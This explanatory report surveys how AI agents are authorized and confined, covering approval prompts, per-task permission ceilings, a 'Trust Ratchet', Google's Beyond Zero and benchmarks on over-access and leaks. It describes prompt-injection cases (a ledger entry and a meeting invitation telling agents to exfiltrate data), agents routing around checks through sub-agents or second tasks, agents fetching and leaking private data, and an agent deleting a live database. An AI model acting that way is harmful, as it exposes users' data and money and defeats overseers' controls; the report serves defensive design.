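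A host name is most useful when it is unexpected. If the agent tries to contact an unfamiliar file-sharing site while paying an invoice, Ana has a good reason to refuse. Host names are less useful when customers share a service, because a storage company might use the same one for Ana's folder and a stranger's, and she couldn't tell which folder would receive her file.

Approving a blocked request also allows later requests to the same destination. The destination stays in the sandbox's policy until somebody destroys and recreates the sandbox, and the approval sets no payee, amount or expiry time. If Ana allows the connection so that her agent can pay €480, the agent can later ask the bank to pay €4,800 without another prompt from OpenShell. NVIDIA recommends writing narrower rules for destinations the agent uses regularly.

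The agent can help write those rules. NVIDIA's *policy advisor* documentation describes an agent proposing rules that specify a host, program, method and path, with a summary of what each rule is for. Allowing one method on a narrow path is safer than allowing everything on a host. But the agent writes the summary, so the operator should judge the proposal by the other fields.

NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) suggests requiring human approval for every unlisted connection in high-security settings or for new agents whose behaviour is still unfamiliar. The second use seems more practical for Ana. She could spend a few days watching which services her agent contacts and then write a fixed list of those to allow.

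### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, published in August 2026, combines checks in the harness with checks on the network and gives both the same limits for each task. It is a proposed architecture with a worked example but no test results, and it suits the kind of programmable network that Cloudflare sells.

Silverlock wants to reduce what an agent can do so that there are fewer decisions to get right. Google's Beyond Zero instead uses a reasoning engine to judge each action. Silverlock considers the two approaches compatible.

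The limits apply to a task, which means one run of an agent and all the work that belongs to it. A person first writes a template for that kind of task. Ana's might allow her agent to read invoices, pay existing suppliers up to €500 and email receipts to her accountant. Before each run, software calculates a ceiling:

ceiling = template ∩ Ana's authority ∩ the agent service's authority ∩ the resource owners' policies

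The symbol ∩ means the task may do only what every part allows. If Ana can't use her business partner's account, the template can't give her agent access to it. The agent can ask for less than this ceiling but not more. Policy can require a person to approve a risky action within the ceiling, but that person can't raise the ceiling during the task.

The agent then gets a credential, possibly through token exchange, that expires by the end of the task. The credential works only with a key that the harness holds and never shares with the language model. Because a DPoP proof doesn't cover the request's body, the harness must also finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly that request, much as ASU runs only its stored copy.

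The most distinctive part is the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions after certain events, such as reading confidential data. The policy specifies these events and their consequences in advance. When a tool returns protected data, the system follows these steps:

1. The harness holds the data back from the model.
2. A central store records the new, narrower permissions.
3. The harness cancels or finishes work that began under the old permissions, and the network control closes or rechecks open connections.
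4. Each component discards its earlier decisions and confirms that it is using the new permissions.
5. The harness gives the data to the model.

The data stay blocked until every confirmation arrives, so the model never has the data while a forbidden route is still open.

Nobody, including the person who started the task, can restore the permissions during it. A new task can have them, but the protected data may enter that task only under restrictions at least as strict as the first task's, unless an authorized process has first lowered the data's classification. Without this rule, an agent could get around the ratchet by passing the data to a second task.

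### The ledger example

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It downloads a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It can also open a support case with the processor if something goes wrong. The ceiling lasts ten minutes and initially allows all four operations:

| Operation | At the start | After the report arrives |
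|---|---|---|
| Download the processor's report | Allowed | Blocked |
| Read the two ledgers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open a support case with the processor | Allowed | Blocked |
| Post a summary to the finance channel | Allowed | Allowed |

The policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds it back until every component has switched to the permissions in the last column. The agent sees the report and reads the ledgers only after that.

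One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the attachment. The network control also blocks a direct connection to the same destination. A fixed allowlist would have permitted the support case, because it was part of the original task.

The summary could also have let data out. To prevent this, a trusted program accepts only a status and numerical totals, with no free text. It stores the result and gives the agent an identifier. The agent can use that identifier to ask the messaging tool to post the result, but it can't choose a different channel or write its own message.

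Ana could use the same method for her receipt. A tool called `send_receipt(receipt_id)` could be limited to sending receipts produced by the bank to her accountant's address. After the agent had read her bank transactions, the policy could remove the agent's general email tool but keep this one.

The ratchet would protect her payment less, because its main purpose is to keep data from leaking. A forged invoice isn't confidential, so the agent could still pay after reading one unless the policy also restricted the agent for reading documents from outsiders. The €500 limit in Ana's template would stop a payment of €4,800 but not a second payment of €480.

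### When one layer fails

The harness and the network control need the same record of the current task, its ceiling and its remaining permissions. If the harness has blocked support cases but the network control still has the old permissions, a script may be able to reach the processor directly. Both layers write to a single activity log, and Silverlock recommends using the same names for operations and destinations in both so their entries can be matched.

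With separate software enforcing the rules, a fault in one layer doesn't automatically disable the other. But the second layer can't catch everything the first one misses:

| Failure | What the other layer can still stop | What may get through |
|---|---|---|
| The harness allows a forbidden tool call | A connection to a blocked destination | A €4,800 payment to the approved bank |
| The network control allows too many destinations | A forbidden tool call | A script's direct connection to a stranger |
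| The shared policy is wrong | Nothing that the policy mistakenly allows | The same mistake in both layers |

If the shared policy service is unreachable, both layers have to fail closed.

The Silverlock model also assumes that each task uses one person's authority. Suppose Ana shares the agent with her business partner, who isn't allowed to see her bank transactions. If the agent summarizes them for Ana and later reuses the summary to answer him, it discloses her data, but the network control doesn't block the message because both the service and the recipient are approved.

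According to Silverlock, no widely used system is known to solve this problem from end to end. It cites CI-Work, a benchmark in which privacy violations occurred in 15.8% to 50.9% of simulated office work. The agent could run separate tasks for Ana and her partner, or use only information that both are allowed to see, but either would make a shared agent less useful. Labelling each piece of data with the people allowed to see it might keep the agent more useful, but software outside the model would have to track those labels even after the model had combined several sources into one answer.

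## Which limits come from system design and which remain

Nobody yet knows how to build a shared agent that reliably keeps one person's data from another, but many of the earlier failures had known remedies. Replit's agent could delete a live database because no code enforced the freeze, and a check outside the model would have stopped it. Binding an approval to an action can therefore fail because the technique is missing or because developers put the parts in the wrong places. A company can fix misplaced parts with existing software, but it has to accept some risk where the technique is missing.

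### A test for each limit

A limit is architectural if moving an existing component out of the agent's reach or into the path of every action would remove it, and technical if it would remain wherever the components were placed.

| Limit | Change to the system | Would the limit disappear? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process stores the approvals | Store them in a separate gateway | Yes |
| A service ignores the approved details | Make the service compare them with each request | Yes |
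| Some actions bypass the check | Remove every connection and credential that works without it | Yes |
| Nobody can fully predict what a program will do | Run the program in a sandbox | No, but the sandbox limits the damage |
| Permitted actions cause harm in combination | Give all the agents one shared record | Only for things the record can count, such as money |
| A spoken request doesn't determine exact permissions | Move the translation to a separate program | No |

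Kodathala and colleagues' audit of agent runtimes supports the first answer, since some of the approval mechanisms they tested kept the approved action fixed. The fourth row is different because Rice's theorem applies to a program that analyses code, regardless of where that program runs.

Architectural limits can still be expensive to remove. Surapani and colleagues point out that the companies that operate tools would have to build the detailed checks, while most of the benefit would go to others. They compare this with the slow adoption of TLS certificates and email authentication. Ana's bank, for example, would have to pay programmers to write code that compares amounts and accounts so that Ana could safely use another company's agent.

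Choosing where to put a check also involves a compromise. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send her salary details to an outside address. A check beside the model can block the email, but not if a sub-agent sends it by another route. A check at the email service covers every message, but it can verify only that the token is valid and the recipient is outside the company. It must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the software that coordinates the agents can trace the request to an invitation, but it can't stop a call that bypasses it. The system therefore needs one check that has information about the task and another that the agent can't avoid.

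### What two surveys found

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for authorizing agents. They then rated how well ten families of mechanisms meet each one:

| Requirement | Best rating | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a person | Substantial | A chain that several organizations can verify |
| State exactly what someone has delegated | Substantial | A shared vocabulary for tasks |
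| Never widen authority as it passes between agents | Complete | A way to verify limits written in ordinary language |
| Limit what actions can do in combination | Partial | Any comparison of total use with the original task |
| End authority when the task ends | Substantial | Expiry that follows the task instead of the clock |
| Check every call outside the model | Complete | A standard that puts every call through such a check |
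| Keep records that nobody can secretly alter | Substantial | A way to match records across organizations |

"Complete" means a mechanism does everything within its declared scope. For example, a sandbox can control every file a program opens, but it doesn't check whether Ana approved an email.

Surapani and colleagues identify runtime enforcement and limits on combined actions as the main unresolved gaps. The enforcement gap is mostly a matter of system design, since several research systems already intercept tool calls before they run. For combined actions, however, no family of mechanisms was rated above "partial", and the survey concludes that a solution needs a new kind of reasoning about whole sequences of actions.

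Two of the survey's authors assigned these ratings using their own judgement, and they initially disagreed on nine of the 70. A low rating means that the sources they reviewed described no better mechanism, though one may exist.

The survey also applied the requirements to an MCP server with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents and an illustrative workflow between two companies. All three lacked limits on combined actions and a way to narrow authority as it passes from one agent to another. According to the survey, this is because the components pass each other a credential but not the task it is for. In Bedrock, for instance, one agent calls another with the permissions of a general role rather than a subset of the permissions the user delegated.

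The November 2026 survey by Zhou and Zhang covers many of the same systems but focuses more on failures between them, such as the loss of limits when an approval becomes a credential. Zhou and Zhang distinguish whether a policy matches what the user meant from whether the software enforces that policy. Better architecture can greatly improve enforcement, but it can't supply a meaning the user never expressed.

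They also suggest that every tool should have an "effect contract" listing the resources it may access, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make. A tool can start forwarding data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same. Comparing the old and new contracts would reveal this, if someone kept them accurate.

### Harm from combined actions

Suppose Ana lets her agent read her calendar and bank balance, and answer emails from suppliers. One supplier asks when she will pay for a large order. The agent replies that she will pay after 20 January, when a client's money should arrive. Ana allowed the agent to read both sources and to reply, but the supplier now knows she is short of cash.

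Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, in which someone combines several harmless-looking queries to work out one person's record. Database designers respond by auditing the queries or adding noise to the answers. Neither method is easy to apply to an agent that combines emails, calendars and bank records in ordinary language.

Software can label data and track which sources contributed to an answer. This would show that Ana's bank balance influenced the email, but not how much the email reveals about the balance. A strict system could block every outside email after the agent reads bank data, but that would also block a harmless reply about a delivery date.

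A shared budget can limit spending because software can count money, but no similar total exists for what a supplier can infer.

The survey's checklist for new systems includes whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. It also includes whether any authorization depends on the model being truthful about its intentions. Surapani and colleagues think most current deployments would do badly on both points.

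### Turning a request into permissions

Ana's original request named a supplier, an amount and a recipient. On a busy day she might just say "sort out the Meyer invoice", which could mean several things:

| What Ana may mean | What the agent needs to do |
|---|---|
| Pay it | Read the invoice and pay €480 |
| Check it | Read the invoice and the original order |
| Query a mistake | Read both and email Meyer Paper |
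| Pass it on | Read the invoice and email it to her accountant |
| Settle the whole account | Read every Meyer Paper invoice and pay the total |

Permissions broad enough for every meaning would let the agent pay all of Meyer Paper's invoices and write to two people. The five meanings share only the permission to read this invoice, which isn't enough to finish any of them. A program can't choose the right set of permissions by analysing the sentence more carefully, because the sentence doesn't specify which meaning was intended.

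Kasselman and colleagues call such a request a mission. In their framework, a planning step turns the mission into specific permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft treats the method as out of scope. OAuth can therefore carry Ana's permissions accurately once somebody has worked out what they are.

Other requests have the same problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the traveller's identity documents. Ana also can't list every permission in advance, because some needs become apparent only during the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways forward: a model can infer what the user wants, or the user can state it through policies and approvals.

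Even a clear request can require different permissions depending on the agent's plan. If Ana asks the agent to check the invoice, it could compare the invoice with her order on her own computer. It could also upload a year of invoices to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan might be necessary for that plan, although the task doesn't need most of them. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan. In simplified form, the agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

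permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions Ana has granted

If the agent finds none, it can ask Ana for a specific addition. Zhou and Zhang also suggest approving in stages. Ana could first let the agent read the invoice and the order, and the agent could then ask her to approve a payment of exactly €480. This works well with bound approvals, because nobody has to infer the right to pay from "sort out". But somebody still has to decide what the agent may read while it investigates.

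### How models fill the gap

*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much private data agents retrieve beyond what a request requires. Its benchmark has 720 tasks in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. If a user asks a banking agent to "check my balance", one tool is enough, but the agent might also fetch the transaction history and card details.

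All seven models called more tools than necessary, averaging between 1.18 and 2.39 times the minimum. The wording of the request mattered most. The models were almost perfect with precise requests but used 2.7 times the necessary number of tools with vague ones.

The researchers suggest an explanation based on the cost of mistakes. Let *θ* be the chance that a task needs a particular tool, *m* the cost of missing a tool it needs, and *u* the cost of an unnecessary call. Calling the tool has an expected cost of (1 − *θ*)*u*, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *θm*. The agent should therefore call the tool when

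θ > u / (u + m)

If failing to call a necessary tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. When a request is vague, more tools might be needed, so more of them pass this threshold. The formula fits the results, but the researchers don't claim that models make this calculation.

Giving the agent an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced excess access without making it miss tools it needed. But someone has to write that list, which is the original problem. Zhang and colleagues also had the models justify each planned call from the user's request and drop any they couldn't, which reduced excess access to private data by 43% without a list.

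*OverAct* probably makes the problem look easier than it is for Ana. The precise and vague versions of each task have the same correct set of tools, determined by a strictly literal reading. "Sort out the Meyer invoice" has several reasonable sets. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this literal minimum from what a user would prefer and from what a company's rules allow. Ana, for example, might be pleased if the agent checked for a duplicate invoice without being asked.

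*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarizes AuthBench, a test of ten models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When inferring which permissions a task needed, the models withheld some necessary access and granted some unnecessary access. Incomplete requests and wording that emphasized convenience led to more errors.

### Checking the translation

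If the agent translates Ana's request into permissions, it writes its own rules. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could then cause the authorization process itself to grant extra authority. This part of the problem comes from the system's architecture, and several designs address it by separating the translation from the decision to grant permissions.

In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), a language model turns a company help desk request for access to "the robot arm" into a structured request, using a database of people and services to identify the right machine. A separate step decides whether to authorize the request, so a mistake by the model doesn't automatically grant access.

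Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) go further in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* by restricting which fields of a permission each source of information can fill in. A language model drafts these short-lived permissions from the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and the system the agent runs on. An ordinary program then checks them before any action takes effect. The permissions can only narrow what the user has authorized. In Ana's case, a tool description could be used to establish that payments need an account number, but not that she wanted to make a payment.

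These checks limit the damage from a bad translation but can't confirm that a translation is correct. If Ana has authorized payments up to €500 but only wanted the invoice checked, a mistaken permission to pay €480 is still within her limit.

The remaining option is to ask Ana. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes permissions for one task at a time. Each service would use a language model to turn the user's task into code. The proposal assumes that the task is unambiguous, the translation is correct and the user reviews every task carefully. For unclear tasks, the paper suggests that the agent restate its interpretation for the user to confirm. If the agent said "I'll pay Meyer Paper €480", Ana could reply "No, just check it".

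Asking Ana about the proposed permissions works only if she understands them and hasn't already answered dozens of similar questions. Companies could also prepare templates for common tasks, though templates are less flexible, even if they are easier to verify. Surapani and colleagues hope for formal methods that connect ordinary language to permissions, but they found none with guarantees. More cryptography wouldn't help, because a signature can prove that Ana's key was used to approve a task, but not that she intended a particular action the agent later derived from it.

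### One agent for several people

An agent that Ana shares with her business partner also has to decide what each of them may learn.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, tested a simpler version of this problem, in which an agent works for one person and writes to another. They created 125 office scenarios, normally with four pieces of information the recipient needed and four that the agent should have withheld. In a negotiation, for example, the agent might find the price at which its own side would walk away. The agent searched simulated emails, chats and calendars, and a language model judged what its final message disclosed. These are four of the nine models:

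| Model | Messages with any leak | Sensitive items leaked | Necessary items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Across the tests, more useful messages tended to leak more, although GPT-4.1 had half as many leaks as Grok-3 and was about as useful.

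Users could unintentionally make the problem worse by telling GPT-5 where to look for information. This nearly doubled the share of messages with a leak, and the messages included less of what the recipient needed. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of messages with a leak only from 27.8% to 21.3%, while the share of necessary items included fell from 93.0% to 81.0%. More reasoning helped slightly.

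None of the tested models is newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better. The judging model agreed with people in 83% to 91% of cases, which makes small differences between models unreliable. The test also involved only one user at a time. A shared agent would have to track several people's rights across many conversations, which is probably harder.

Giving Ana and her partner separate agents, each with access only to its own user's data, would remove most of this risk. By the test above, the leak is an architectural limit if they are willing to give up a shared agent, but a technical one if they want a single agent that remembers everything and tells each person only what that person is allowed to know.

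### Better decisions or smaller permissions

Google and Cloudflare have proposed different responses to these remaining limits. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan to decide whether to allow each action on each resource. Fixed rules provide a minimum level of security. In addition to these rules, a reasoning engine evaluates who is asking, what the data are, what work the person has been assigned and how the person or agent has behaved recently. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as a request for a manager's approval.

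Much of this analysis happens in advance, because a language model would be too slow to analyze each request from scratch. A slower investigation can continue afterwards and cut off access if it finds a pattern of misuse.

Their example is SalesGenie, an agent with permission to read sales reports. It tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Under Google's older model, the request succeeds because the user and the agent both have valid credentials. The new engine detects that the user works on financial services accounts in one region, while only the strategy and finance teams normally open this document, so it requires the user to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data.

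Google's *Going Beyond Zero* says that early internal prototypes and deployments are improving the detection of access abuse, but it gives no error rates.

Silverlock prefers to reduce each task's authority and objects to relying on inferred intent, because an attacker can influence the inference through the same text that misleads the agent. For example, a forged invoice could lead both the agent and the reasoning engine to treat a payment as routine. Valente and Zalewski partly accept the general concern. They keep fixed rules because a fully dynamic system would be hard to verify in advance.

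*SudoBench* (2026) gives some evidence that better information doesn't reliably produce good decisions. It tests ten models on pairs of requests, one authorized and one not. Without information about authorization, the models handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs. In one group of tests, labels showing where each instruction came from raised this from 6.2% to 49.6%. With these labels, the models rejected 91.2% of unauthorized requests but carried out 58.0% of authorized ones. Adding further context made six of the ten models worse on these tests. Some failures came from a limit on the number of turns, and the models were acting as agents rather than separate reviewers, so a purpose-built engine might do better.

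The best objection to smaller permissions is that a harmful action may be identical to a useful one. Ana's agent needs permission to pay Meyer Paper €480. A forged invoice for the same amount fits that permission exactly if the thief has already changed the account in her supplier list. Only context, such as the date of that change, makes the payment suspicious. Someone also has to choose the permissions before the task begins, and so must still interpret "sort out the Meyer invoice". Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will also block harmless work.

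The safest combination of the two approaches would let the reasoning engine refuse an action or require approval, but never permit anything outside the fixed limits. Valente and Zalewski also imagine the engine removing some challenges, such as a request to touch a security key, when it rates the risk as low. If the engine wrongly rated Ana's payment as low risk, it could remove the approval that should have caught the error.
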